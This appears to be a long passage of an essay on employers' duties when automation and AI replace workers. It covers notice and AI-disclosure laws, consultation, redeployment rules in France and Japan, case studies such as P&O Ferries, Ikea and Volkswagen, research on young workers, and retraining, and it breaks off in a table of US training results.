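Listed companies must also control news that could move their share price. Block's shares jumped when it announced its layoffs, so anyone who had known beforehand could have made a lot of money. A company in that position can tell its staff and the market at the same time and let the notice period run afterwards. Cutting six jobs at an insurer with 50,000 staff wouldn't move the share price.

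### Whether notice helps

The best recent evidence comes from Sweden, where collective agreements give long-serving white-collar workers an extra six months' notice once they turn 55. "Mandatory Notice of Layoff, Job Search, and Efficiency" (2025), by Jonas Cederlöf, Peter Fredriksson, Arash Nekoei and David Seim, compares workers dismissed just before and just after that birthday, who are otherwise much alike. Those entitled to the longer notice spent less time without work and earned more in their next jobs, probably because they could search while still employed.

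One drawback of notice is that people who know they are leaving tend to work less hard. Some Swedish employers and workers therefore agreed on an earlier departure in exchange for extra severance pay. The economists' model predicts such bargains where keeping the worker on would waste the most output.

These workers are more like the claims handler than steelworkers are, although she is ten years younger. Even a small increase in her later pay would justify the cost of notice. Two months' notice costs the insurer at most 5,600 in delayed savings, and nothing if the notice runs while it is still installing the program. If notice raised her later pay by 1%, or 480 a year, she would gain about 6,300 over 20 years at the 5% discount rate used earlier.

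Older American studies also found that notice helped, but they are less reliable. Ronald Ehrenberg and George Jakubson found in 1988 that displaced workers who had received notice were more likely to avoid unemployment, though notice did little for those who still became unemployed. Christopher Ruhm found in 1994 that people with at least two months' written notice later earned about 10% more than people with none. If that gain lasted 20 years, it would cancel the claims handler's whole expected loss, which is hard to believe. Few American employers had to give notice in the years these studies covered, and those that chose to may have been better employers with more employable staff.

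### Who is entitled to notice

The United States passed its main notice law, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, in 1988. It requires employers with at least 100 full-time staff to give 60 days' written notice of plant closings and mass layoffs. Several states have stricter versions, including California's Cal/WARN. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026) sets out the thresholds for both the federal and California laws. The European Union's Collective Redundancies Directive requires employers to consult workers' representatives and notify a public authority before large dismissals.

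The Canada Labour Code also has a separate rule on new technology for unionised employers in federally regulated industries such as banking, railways and telecommunications. An employer that plans a technological change likely to affect the job security or conditions of a significant number of employees must tell the union 120 days ahead, unless their contract has its own procedure. The union can then ask the labour board for permission to reopen bargaining in the middle of a contract, and the employer must delay the change while the board decides.

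| Law | What triggers it | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| US WARN Act | A closing that costs 50 jobs, or a layoff of 500 people, or of 50 to 499 if they are a third of the site's staff | 60 days |
| Cal/WARN | A layoff of 50 people within 30 days, at a site that employs 75 | 60 days |
| EU directive | Depending on the country, 20 dismissals in 90 days, or 10 to 30 in 30 days according to the size of the site | 30 days after notifying the authority |
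| Britain | 20 dismissals at one site within 90 days | 30 days, or 45 for 100 or more |
| Canada Labour Code, technological change | New equipment that affects a significant number of unionised employees | 120 days |

If the insurer dismisses only six claims handlers, none of the first four laws applies. The Canadian rule comes closest to the right idea, because introducing the technology triggers the employer's duty, rather than the number of dismissals. But the rule is federal and Canada's provinces regulate employment at insurers, so it wouldn't help the claims handler either.

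Her notice therefore depends on the law on individual dismissals, which varies far more between countries. With 12 years' service she would be entitled to 12 weeks in Britain and five months in Germany. In the United States, no general rule entitles her to any notice. The mass-layoff laws grew out of factory closures that could ruin a whole town. Their thresholds suit such closures but are poorly suited to office automation, because a company can replace a few people in each of a hundred departments without reaching 50 at one site.

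### Telling workers the real reason

The claims handler needs to know why she is losing her job so she can decide what to do next. If the insurer blames weak sales, she may apply to other insurers, some of which are buying the same program. If it tells her about the program, she can look for work the program can't do. A false reason also makes an unjustified dismissal harder to challenge. Zhou, the quality assurance supervisor in Hangzhou, found out only during arbitration that AI was the cause.

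Falsely blaming AI is just as wrong. A company that hired too many people and blames automation when it cuts jobs may scare its former staff out of an occupation where they could still find work. The California committee cites a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers by the job-search site Resume.org, in which 59% admitted to emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders".

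In 2025, New York tried to find out whether AI was behind layoffs by adding a question about it to the notices that employers must file before mass layoffs. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that a year later no employer had cited AI. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, counted more than 160 notices, none of which attributed the layoffs solely to AI.

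One possible explanation is that AI rarely causes mass layoffs. Employers nationally attributed about 4.5% of announced job cuts to AI in 2025. At that rate, about seven of New York's 160 notices would have cited AI, and the chance that none would is about one in 1,700. If the rate were 1%, the chance would be one in five. The comparison is rough because a few very large announcements make up much of the national figure, and those companies may have dismissed few people in New York.

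Incentives probably explain more. Mentioning AI may please investors, but ticking a box on a public form invites hostile headlines and questions from a union. Employers can also honestly leave the box blank, since most layoffs have several causes. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, said "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

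### California's law and its relatives

CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) describes how California lawmakers weakened a bill on jobs lost to technology. An early version would have required 90 days' notice before AI or other automation displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. Larger employers would also have had to give those workers first bid on other jobs in the company. Later changes cut the notice to 60 days and raised the trigger to 50 workers. Lawmakers also removed a requirement that companies tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI.

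Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of the bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. An employer that already has to give notice under Cal/WARN must add certain details if AI or other automation caused the layoff "in whole or in substantial part", including which of the workers' tasks it will automate. The state will publish quarterly summaries and must report to the legislature on AI and hiring by January 2028. The thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties stay as they were, according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, a summary by the employment law firm Littler.

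The words "in substantial part" correct an obvious mistake in the bill, which had covered only layoffs caused "in whole" by automation. The business association used New York's record to argue that nobody could establish that automation was the only cause, and the committee agreed and widened the test. Employers must now decide what counts as substantial, and the simplest way is to ask how many of the jobs they would have kept without the technology. The claims handlers' employer would have kept all six. Block, which had also hired too many people, would have kept some of the jobs it cut, but far from all of them.

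Opponents also complained that the bill treated layoffs of the same size differently depending on their cause. That is a fair objection to the right to bid for other jobs, since someone who loses work in a recession needs a new job just as badly. It is a much weaker objection to a duty to explain the cause, which is a small burden for an honest employer. Enforcement is still a weakness, because Cal/WARN's main penalties are for failing to give notice, and an employer that gives notice on time but writes "restructuring" as the reason takes a smaller risk.

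Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, in force since October 2026, requires employers to disclose in their WARN notices whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. "Connected to" is a looser test than California's and should be harder to avoid. In Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would have the Department of Labor publish figures on layoffs linked to AI, which both companies and federal agencies would have to supply. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced it in 2025, and House members followed in June 2026, but neither chamber has passed it.

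New York's legislature has approved a broader measure. The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) reported in June that businesses with more than 50 employees might have to file yearly reports on AI and hiring. According to the sponsors' statement, the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), the reports would cover workers displaced by AI, hours cut, jobs created and posts left empty. The bill still needed the governor's signature in late August. It would cover cases that layoff notices miss, including the six claims handlers and any colleagues the insurer doesn't replace when they retire. But it would rely on the same employers to give the cause truthfully, and an individual worker would learn nothing about her own job from a yearly total sent to the state.

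### Consulting before the decision is final

People who do a job know things about it that managers don't. The union at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, for example, knew that calls were rising. The claims handlers could tell the insurer which files the program gets wrong and which two of them would happily leave with a decent payment. Employers also have a moral reason to consult workers, even when the workers have nothing useful to add. The decision will cost each dismissed worker more than a year's pay, and making it without hearing them is disrespectful.

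The EU directive requires consultation "in good time" and with a view to reaching agreement. The talks must cover ways to avoid dismissals, reduce their number and soften the consequences, and the employer must give its reasons in writing. In *Junk v Kühnel* (2005), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an employer can't give notice of dismissal until the consultation is over. The employer must consult workers while it can still change its plans, but it doesn't have to accept their proposals.

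Germany gives workers more rights. Employees there can elect a works council, which represents them and is separate from any union. In a company with more than 20 employees, management must negotiate with the council over major changes, such as fundamentally new working methods. The two sides discuss whether, when and how to make the change, and then a social plan to compensate workers who lose out. If they can't agree, a conciliation board can impose a social plan but can't stop the change.

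Six dismissals at a large insurer might not count as a major change. But German employers must also hear the works council's views before each dismissal, and a dismissal is void if they don't. Of the consultation rules described here, only this one would certainly protect the claims handler if her workplace had a council.

US law similarly distinguishes the decision from its effects, but only for workers with a union. In *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981), a cleaning company ended its contract with a Brooklyn nursing home after a fee dispute and dismissed about 35 people who worked there. Their new union had wanted to bargain first. The Supreme Court held that an employer needn't bargain over a decision to close part of its business for purely economic reasons, because the burden on the business outweighs what the union's participation could add. The employer must still bargain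 over the effects, such as severance pay and the order of dismissals, while bargaining can still make a difference.

The Court expressly left open whether employers must bargain over automation. Its reasoning favours bargaining where a union could offer something that might change the employer's mind. The cleaners could not change the nursing home's fee, but a union can negotiate the cost of labour. Yet the claims handlers would have to accept a 70% pay cut to match the price of the program. A union in that position should focus on timing, the number of dismissals and the terms, which the employer has to discuss anyway.

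Some unions can get much more than the law gives them. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation, and ratified a new contract in February 2025 that runs until September 2030. It bans fully automated equipment, meaning machinery that works without human interaction. Employers can introduce semi-automated equipment only after they have agreed with the union on staffing and protections for the workforce. These terms go far beyond consultation, because the union can refuse the equipment. They also reflect the dockworkers' unusual power, since a dock strike holds up a large part of the country's trade within days. The claims handlers have much less leverage, because the insurer could respond to a strike by switching on the program sooner.

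### Spencer's case for sharing the decision

Even good consultation leaves the choice of technology with management. Spencer (2022) argues in *Automation and Well-Being* that workers should share in that choice. Most people have to work for a living, and once they take a job they follow orders. Spencer says standard economics nonetheless treats them as free because they can choose between jobs. If managers use a new program to speed up the work or take away its interesting parts, staff can be worse off even if no one loses a job.

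Spencer thinks that automation could instead give people shorter hours and better work. He argues that it hasn't because workers have lost bargaining power, which has let the owners of capital keep most of the gains. His remedies range from works councils and profit-sharing to firms that workers own and run. If the claims handlers had shared in the decision, they might have asked for a program that sorts documents and chases missing forms but leaves them the difficult conversations. Or all ten might have taken shorter hours in return for part of the savings.

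German evidence on a related arrangement suggests that workers with a vote would not block investment, although employers fear they would. In "Labor in the Boardroom" (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded just before and after a 1994 reform, which ended the requirement that workers elect a third of the board in new stock corporations. They found that companies with worker directors built up more capital. But those companies didn't share more of their earnings with workers, which should temper Spencer's hopes. A third of the seats gives workers information and influence, but shareholders can still outvote them.

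A works council may also protect the permanent staff who elect it at the expense of temporary staff or future applicants. Spencer replies that a well-functioning council would consider outsiders and use technology to share out good jobs and shorter hours, but members who face re-election have little reason to do so. The claims handler still has a case for a say in the decision, because she is one of the people it affects most. American unions have a similar aim. In the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) statement on the new laws, Liz Shuler, president of the national federation AFL-CIO, said there was "still a long way to go" before workers have a say in how employers introduce AI.

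### How employers avoid these duties

A consultation is probably a sham if the employer has already signed the software contract, chosen who will leave and fixed the date. One useful check is to ask management what evidence would change the plan. If nobody can name any, the talks can cover only the terms of departure, and it would be more honest to tell the staff that.

Paying people in place of notice is harder to judge. The claims handler gets the same two months' pay whether or not she works, but if the insurer dismisses her on the spot, she has to apply for jobs while unemployed. The Swedish results suggest that this matters. Workers in Sweden agreed to their bargains, unlike someone dismissed on the spot. An employer can give her the same say by letting her choose between the notice and the money.

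An employer that fails to give the notice required by the US WARN Act generally owes each worker back pay and benefits for up to 60 days, about what it would have paid them to work through the notice period. It loses only their work, and may accept that loss to keep its plans secret. The US General Accounting Office estimated in 2003 that employers had given notice in only about a third of the 2001 closures and mass layoffs that appeared to require it.

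Employers can also split their cuts. A company that wants to dismiss 60 people might let 30 go in January and 30 in March. The WARN Act counts both groups together if they work at the same site and leave within 90 days, unless the employer shows that the causes were separate. Splitting by place is easier and can happen without any plan to avoid the law. When the British retailers Woolworths and Ethel Austin collapsed, about 4,400 workers got no compensation for the lack of consultation because their shops had fewer than 20 staff. The EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2015 that each shop could count as a separate establishment. An employer acting in good faith can count everyone who loses a job to the same program, wherever they work, and consult them all.

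### P&O Ferries

On 17 March 2022, P&O Ferries told 786 seafarers in a recorded video that it was dismissing them immediately. Cheaper agency crews were already waiting to board the ships. A week later the chief executive, Peter Hebblethwaite, told members of Parliament that the company had undoubtedly been required to consult the unions. "We chose not to do so," he said, because no union could have accepted the plan.

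P&O replaced its workers with other people rather than machines, but the British duty to consult covers any large group of dismissals unrelated to the workers' conduct or ability. The company was fairly open about its reason. It was losing about £100 million a year and wanted a cheaper way to crew its ships. But it failed to warn or consult the workers before dismissing them.

Hebblethwaite may have been right that the unions would never agree, but that is a poor excuse for not consulting them, since talks might still have led to better terms, more volunteers or a slower change. The company was probably more worried that 45 days of talks would give the crews time to organise a strike while they still controlled the ships. Employers facing a powerful union have good reason to fear that, but a right to consultation does little for workers if employers may ignore it whenever workers could use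 the time to put pressure on them.

The secrecy also disrupted P&O's operations. The old crews had no chance to hand over to the new ones, and inspectors detained one ship, the *European Causeway*, over failures that included inadequate crew training and unfamiliarity with the vessel. P&O's passenger service between Dover and Calais stopped for more than a month.

P&O offered settlements worth £36.5 million, an average of about £46,000 a person. They included 13 weeks' pay in place of consultation, almost exactly the maximum of 90 days' pay that a tribunal could have awarded. The company had in effect calculated the penalty for breaking the law and paid it in advance. That August, the Insolvency Service, which investigates company misconduct, decided not to bring criminal charges because it saw no realistic prospect of a conviction.

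Parliament has since raised the maximum award for failing to consult to 180 days' pay, starting in April 2026. For someone on the claims handler's salary that is about 24,000, which is less than the insurer saves in nine months by replacing her, so an employer that expects to save for years could still decide to pay rather than consult. A German employer with a works council doesn't have that option, because a dismissal without a hearing has no legal effect and the worker keeps her job.

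## Moving workers to other jobs instead of dismissing them

Even with full notice and an honest consultation, the claims handler can expect to lose about 62,000 if the insurer dismisses her. Another job in the company could prevent most of that loss. The insurer can try several options before dismissing six of its ten claims handlers.

### The alternatives and who pays for them

Attrition disturbs current staff the least, but it is slow and expensive in a small department. Suppose one claims handler leaves each year, and the insurer brings in the program only as fast as people leave. The insurer would employ six more people than it needs in the first year, five in the second and so on, for a total of 21 person-years of work that the program could have done more cheaply. At 33,600 per person-year, the insurer would forgo 705,600 in savings, nearly twice the 372,000 that six dismissed workers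 could expect to lose.

Attrition works much better across a whole company. If a tenth of the insurer's 50,000 staff leave each year, about 400 jobs open up every month, and the insurer could move the six claims handlers into some of them. Part of the harm then falls on outside applicants who would otherwise have got those jobs.

Shorter hours suit a smaller drop in work. If the program did a fifth of the department's work, all ten employees could go down to four days a week. They would lose a fifth of their pay unless the employer or the government made it up. Germany's short-time work scheme replaces part of the pay lost this way, but only when the shortage of work is temporary. It wouldn't apply here, because the insurer plans to keep the program.

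If a suitable vacancy exists, moving the claims handler to it at the same pay is usually the cheapest way to protect her. Six weeks of training would cost the insurer about 5,500 in wages, but it would have had to train an outsider too. If the vacancy pays less, a permanent pay cut of more than about 10% would leave her worse off on average than dismissal. The insurer could instead freeze her pay at 4,000 a month until the rate for the new job catches up. If that rate is 3,400 and rises by 2% a year, the freeze would last about eight years, and she and the insurer would share the cost of the pay difference.

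With voluntary departure, the employer offers money to anyone willing to leave. Those who accept tend to be people who lose least by going, such as workers close to retirement. But people with good prospects elsewhere also accept, and they may be the ones the employer most wants to keep. Governments can cover some of the cost of all these measures, for example through tax credits for employers that keep staff.

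### The French duty to adapt and redeploy

The French duty to train and redeploy workers applies to every dismissal for economic reasons, including technological change. The employer must also look for available jobs in France at other companies in the same group that can exchange staff with it, according to *Article L1233-4 of the French Labour Code*, an English translation from French Business Law.

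The new job should be in the same category as the old one, or an equivalent job with equivalent pay. An employer can move someone to a lower category only with that person's express agreement, and must make precise, written offers, according to French Business Law's *Article L1233-4*. An employer can't withhold a vacancy just because the worker would need some training to fill it, according to Michelet's *Licenciement économique : l'employeur doit proposer la formation complémentaire* (2022). However, the courts don't expect the employer to train the worker for a different profession.

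A French judge hearing the claims handler's case would ask which posts were open while the insurer was preparing to dismiss her. The insurer should have offered her a job in the complaints department that takes three weeks to learn, but it didn't have to offer her one as an actuary. If nothing suitable was open, it didn't have to create a job. With hundreds of posts coming free each month, an insurer of this size would struggle to convince a judge that none was suitable.

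If the search was inadequate, the dismissal lacks a "real and serious cause" and the insurer owes her compensation. For someone with 12 years' service, the statutory scale runs from 3 to 11 months' pay, or 12,000 to 44,000. The insurer would recover even the maximum in under 16 months. The rule does more for workers whose employers want to obey the law, because it requires a search before dismissal and specifies what the employer must offer.

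### The four factors in Japan

Sugeno and Yamakoshi, in *Dismissals in Japan*, explain that the country's Civil Code still lets either side end a permanent contract with two weeks' notice. In the 1950s, however, judges began to strike down dismissals as an abuse of that right. Under the Labor Contract Act, a dismissal is now invalid if it lacks objectively reasonable grounds and isn't appropriate "in general societal terms". When an employer cuts jobs for economic reasons, the courts consider four factors:

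1. Need: did the employer have to reduce its workforce?
2. Efforts to avoid dismissal: did it try other measures?
3. Fair selection: did it choose people by objective criteria?
4. Fair procedure: did it explain its plans and consult the workers or their union?

Lawyers give different accounts of what counts as a need for job cuts. City-Yuwa's *Individual Employee Termination (Japan)* says an employer must show financial difficulties, such as insolvency or accumulated losses. The claims handler's employer, a profitable insurer, would fail that test. But *FAQs on Reduction in Force* reports that courts have also accepted strategic reasons, such as closing a division. The insurer could argue that replacing most of a department is similar, but this would be harder while the company as a whole was recruiting.

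The claims handler's best argument would probably be that the insurer didn't try hard enough to avoid dismissing her. Law firms such as Nishimura & Asahi advise employers to try transfers, secondments to other companies and voluntary resignation first. The legal guide Legal 500 adds cutting overtime and executive pay, halting new hiring, and letting fixed-term contracts lapse. If two of her colleagues were willing to leave in return for a payment, a judge would ask why the insurer hadn't offered them one.

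Employers don't have to try every measure on the list. Monolith Law Office describes a 2023 case in which Carnival Japan had dismissed staff because the pandemic stopped its cruises. The company hadn't asked for volunteers to leave, but the Tokyo District Court accepted its explanation that it might have lost specialists it needed to start again. The insurer can't give that reason, because it doesn't expect the old work to return.

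How far an employer must search for another job for the worker also depends on how it normally manages staff. Many Japanese companies move staff between jobs as they see fit, and according to guidelines from the labour ministry, MHLW, courts tend to expect such companies to make broad use of transfers before dismissing anyone. This is fair, because workers who have to accept transfers should be able to count on one if their job is eliminated. If the insurer had hired the claims handler only to handle claims, her protection might be weaker. The research institute JILPT describes a continuing debate over workers hired on those terms.

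The judge would then ask why the insurer chose her rather than one of the four who stayed, and whether it had discussed the cuts with staff. She would have a good chance of winning. A court case takes about a year on average, so she might receive 48,000 in back pay, and the insurer would have to keep paying her salary, although she couldn't make it give her work. Most disputes never reach a court judgment. Labour tribunals are quicker and less formal than the courts, and Sugeno and Yamakoshi cite a survey of tribunal cases in which the average payment was three to four months' salary. For her that would be 12,000 to 16,000, less than half of what the insurer saves in a year.

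### Young workers and robots in Germany

A judge in Japan may count a hiring freeze in the employer's favour, although it hurts people looking for their first job. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, measured how industrial robots affected existing workers and people looking for their first job in Germany between 1994 and 2014. They estimated how many robots each of 402 local areas would have gained if each industry had installed them at its national rate everywhere. They used robot installations in other rich countries to predict those in Germany, so that they could separate the effect of better robots from the effect of German business conditions.

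Each additional robot eliminated about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but growth in services made up for the loss. The next table breaks down the fall in manufacturing jobs. It gives the effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers, as a percentage of all jobs in the area in 1994.

| Group | Effect on manufacturing jobs by 2014 |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing workers still at the plant where they worked in 1994 | +0.17 |
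| Manufacturing workers who had moved to another plant | −0.25 |
| People who started work after 1994 | −0.25 |
| People who in 1994 worked in another sector or area, or had no job | −0.14 |
| Total | −0.47 |

Workers who already had a manufacturing job were more likely to be with the same employer 20 years later if robots had spread in their area. Their employment at other plants fell by more than this gain, but the net loss accounts for only about a sixth of the total decline in manufacturing jobs. People who hadn't yet started work account for more than half.

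About three-quarters of the increase in workers staying at their plant came from people who had moved to a different occupation there, usually one with less routine work and often with better pay. Workers who had to leave their plant lost earnings. These results support redeployment, but Dauth and colleagues attribute part of the effect to growing demand at the plants that bought robots. An employer with no growing department has fewer places to move people. The Dutch study of automating firms found instead that existing workers became more likely to leave. The results may differ because the Dutch study covered many kinds of automation, including in services, and followed individual firms rather than areas.

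Young people seem to have done better where unions were strong, even though existing workers there were more likely to keep their jobs. In areas with above-average union membership, existing workers were about twice as likely to be kept on because of robots, and the loss of manufacturing jobs among new entrants was 0.13 instead of 0.42. Both differences are small enough to be chance, and the areas may have differed in other ways. Still, they are a reason to doubt that every job an employer saves for an existing worker means one fewer for a young person.

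### Young workers and AI in the United States

American employers can dismiss most staff at will, so they have less need to protect existing workers by hiring fewer new ones. Yet AI appears to be affecting young Americans in much the same way. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an update of their August 2025 study. They used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, and ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do.

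Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Experienced workers show no such gap. Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but those already in them did not lose their jobs more often than before.

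The three economists don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. Part of it began before ChatGPT came out, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed, from about 18% to 9%. In a summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that results adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. But the gap has kept widening, and it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do the work rather than to help them with it. Interest rates, a common alternative explanation, peaked long before June 2026.

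### Whether employers owe anything to people they never hire

Someone who never gets a first job in claims handling may lose more than the managers of the six claims handlers notice, but probably less than the claims handler would lose if she were dismissed. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found in 2012 that Canadian men who graduated in a recession earned about 9% less at first, and that the gap closed within ten years. In total, the graduates lost a little under half a year's pay, compared with 1.3 years' pay for the claims handler. Young people can also change their plans more easily. In German areas with more robots, they were more likely to go to university and less likely to do an apprenticeship, and Dauth and colleagues think they may even have gained in the long run.

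An employer that can't avoid hurting someone has good reason to put existing staff ahead of people it might have hired, because someone who never applied has no shared history with the employer and can't show that it would have hired them. If a whole occupation stops taking beginners, the loss is real, but only public policy can deal with it, because no single employer caused it.

Employers owe something to people they have encouraged to count on a job. An insurer that expects a program to take over claims handling shouldn't advertise the job as the start of a long career. A trainee who turned down other offers because the company usually keeps its trainees has a reliance claim much like that of the Youngstown steelworkers. The company should at least tell the trainee early that the practice has changed.

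An employer also benefits from continuing to hire a few beginners. Employment has grown for experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. The insurer will need people to replace the four remaining claims handlers when they retire, and new handlers have to work on ordinary claims before they can learn to judge suspicious ones.

### Ikea's call-centre staff

Ikea is the best-known employer to have moved people to other work after introducing a chatbot. Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores, launched the chatbot, Billie, in 2021. The company announced in *AI and Remote Selling bring IKEA design expertise to the many* (2023) that by June 2023 it had retrained 8,500 call-centre workers in skills such as remote interior design, sales and handling complicated customer problems. Billie had resolved 47% of the enquiries it received, 3.2 million in all, and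 saved nearly €13 million.

Those figures suggest that Billie had replaced far fewer than 8,500 people. Over about two years, 3.2 million enquiries come to less than one per worker per working day. If each person could answer 20 a day, fewer than 400 people could have handled them all. The savings were only about €1,500 for each worker Ingka retrained. The company could move people gradually while most of their old work was still there.

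Ingka also had useful work for them. Online orders had soared during the pandemic and calls had risen to up to three times their normal level, according to Zillman (2026), in *Inside Ikea's big bet on humans in the age of AI*. Staff already knew the products and the delivery system, so they could learn to plan a kitchen over the phone. The advice is free, but it helps sell furniture. Sales through the remote centres rose from €1.08 billion to €1.25 billion in the last financial year.

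The programme has not transformed the business, though. Ingka reported remote sales of €1.3 billion for the year to August 2022, 3.3% of its total, and aimed to raise that share to 10%. State of AI's *IKEA Really Did Retrain 8,500 Workers Instead of Firing Them* (2026) calculates that the share is still about 3%, and suggests that the older figure may have included more kinds of sales. Without figures for running costs, outsiders cannot tell how much profit the centres make.

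The programme also didn't give staff permanent security. Billie now deals with 74% of the customers who use it, and Ingka's digital chief didn't rule out future layoffs when Zillman asked. In March 2026 Ingka announced that it would cut 800 office jobs, though it spared the remote centres and didn't attribute the cuts to AI (Eurofound, 2026). Still, moving call-centre staff to other work has protected them for five years, a good result for a few weeks of training each. The claims handler's employer could do the same if it had a growing need for work similar to hers, such as investigating fraud or helping customers after a flood. Merely giving her a new title in a shrinking department would only postpone her dismissal.

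### Volkswagen's agreement

Volkswagen faced the same choice on a much larger scale, though because it had too much capacity rather than because a new machine had made workers unnecessary. In December 2024 it agreed with its union and works council to cut more than 35,000 jobs in Germany by 2030. According to Transport Topics' *VW Deal for 120,000 Workers Avoids Layoffs, Plant Closures*, the deal covered 120,000 workers and ruled out compulsory layoffs over that period, with the cuts to come from early retirement and buyouts. Volkswagen (2024) expected to reduce its capacity by 734,000 vehicles a year and its labour costs by €1.5 billion.

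Ordinary retirement couldn't have produced cuts that large. If people work for 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, about 2.5% retire each year. Over six years, that would shrink the workforce of 120,000 by 18,000, and only if the company replaced none of the retirees. About 17,000 more workers would have to leave early, which explains the need for buyouts.

Existing staff gave up some bonuses in return for the agreement's job protection. Young people also lost out, because the company would offer fewer trainees permanent jobs (Raymunt, 2024). The trainees had far less say than the permanent staff, and a works council that wants to be fair to them should at least negotiate help for those the company turns away.

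Volkswagen's 2024 cuts weren't enough, and in September 2026 it approved a plan to cut 50,000 jobs. *Volkswagen approves plan to cut 50,000 jobs in broad overhaul* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that this doubled the reductions across the group since late 2024. Later that month the company gave notice to end most of its collective agreements, Kleinschmidt reported in *Volkswagen kündigt fast alle Tarifverträge* (2026). By October it also wanted to negotiate over a transfer company, which employs surplus workers for a limited time while they look for other jobs. Until then it had relied mainly on partial retirement and severance payments, according to MOZ's *Stellenabbau* (2026).

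Each round of a voluntary scheme has to offer more than the last, because the people most willing to leave go first. These schemes work best when the employer starts early. Porsche, a Volkswagen subsidiary, plans to cut a further 5,000 jobs by 2035, largely through attrition, partial retirement and voluntary severance, and has extended its job guarantee to the same year.

### Sham redeployment

Some employers offer a worse job in the hope that the worker will refuse it. The insurer might offer the claims handler a warehouse job 200 kilometres away, then record that she had turned down another job. Zhou's employer in Hangzhou may have thought the new job was worth 40% less pay, but an employer that wanted him to refuse could have made the same offer.

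The law can make this tactic more or less tempting. In Britain, a redundant worker who unreasonably refuses suitable alternative work loses her statutory redundancy payment, so an employer saves money if it can make a bad offer look suitable. A four-week trial period gives her some protection, because she can still claim the payment if the job turns out to be unsuitable. French Business Law's *Article L1233-3* treats dismissal after a worker refuses a change to an essential part of her contract as an economic dismissal, provided the change has an economic cause. Her refusal isn't misconduct, and the courts still expect the employer to look for other posts.

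Strict protection against dismissal can encourage a crueller kind of reassignment. In 2013 The New York Times described Sony employees near Sendai who had refused early retirement and spent their days in a room with almost nothing to do. Sony said it was helping them find new jobs. Critics called such places "chasing-out rooms", meant to make workers resign out of boredom or shame. A worker who resigns can't ask a judge to apply the four factors.

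A manager can check whether an offer is genuine by asking what would happen if the worker accepted or refused it. A real job has a budget and a supervisor who expects her, and the company would fill the post if she said no. An offer is suspect if she has two days to decide or nobody can describe the work.

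## Retraining and help in finding new work

If no department at the insurer needs the claims handler, her next job will be with another employer. Employers often promise retraining in such cases, which could mean anything from a year at college on full pay to access to some online videos.

### What a duty to retrain could mean

In its narrowest form, the duty to retrain covers only other jobs in the same company, as in France. The employer knows what the new job involves and will depend on the worker to do it well, so it has good reason to train them properly.

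The insurer could also train her for a specific vacancy at another employer. If a nearby hospital needed someone to settle billing disputes, the insurer and the hospital could agree on what she has to learn, and the insurer could pay for the course. She would start the course knowing a job was waiting, although the hospital could still change its mind.

Or the insurer could give her 5,000 to spend on any training she likes. That respects her judgement about what to do next, but she may not know which courses lead to jobs, and the people selling the courses have little reason to tell her.

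The employer owes the worker help in recovering her earnings, and a course is only one way to provide it. A diploma is little help unless it leads to decent work. If her manager calls a former colleague and gets her a job at similar pay, he has done more for her than most courses would.

### Why firms rarely pay for skills that others can use

In *Human Capital* (1964), the economist Gary Becker argued that an employer can't recover the cost of teaching a worker a skill that many companies want, such as accountancy. Once she has the skill, the employer must pay her what she is worth to those companies or lose her to one of them. Becker therefore expected workers to pay for such training themselves, usually by accepting lower wages while they learn.

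Many firms do pay to teach workers general skills, and Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke later explained why. Changing jobs is difficult, and rival employers can't easily tell how good a trained worker is. Training therefore raises her pay by less than her output, and her employer keeps the difference.

That incentive disappears when the employer is about to dismiss her, because the insurer gains nothing from skills she will use at a hospital. The hospital would gain, but it doesn't know her yet. She would gain most, but she would have to pay just as her wages stop, and banks seldom lend on the prospect of a better job. Worthwhile training may therefore never happen unless someone requires the employer to pay for it or collects the money from employers in advance.

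### What staff help and public training achieved in the United States

The largest randomised test is in Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, often called the WIA Gold Standard study after the Workforce Investment Act. It covered two federal programmes, one of them specifically for displaced workers. Between November 2011 and April 2013, researchers randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers in 28 areas to three groups. One group could use everything the programmes offered. Another could get help from staff but no training money from the programmes for 15 months. The third could use only the basic services open to everyone, such as job listings.

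| What the programmes added | Effect on earnings, survey (30 months) | Effect on earnings, official records (36 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff help, compared with basic services | +$7,100 (20%) | +$3,300 (7%) |
| Access to training money as well, compared with staff help alone | −$3,700, could be chance | −$1,500, could be chance |

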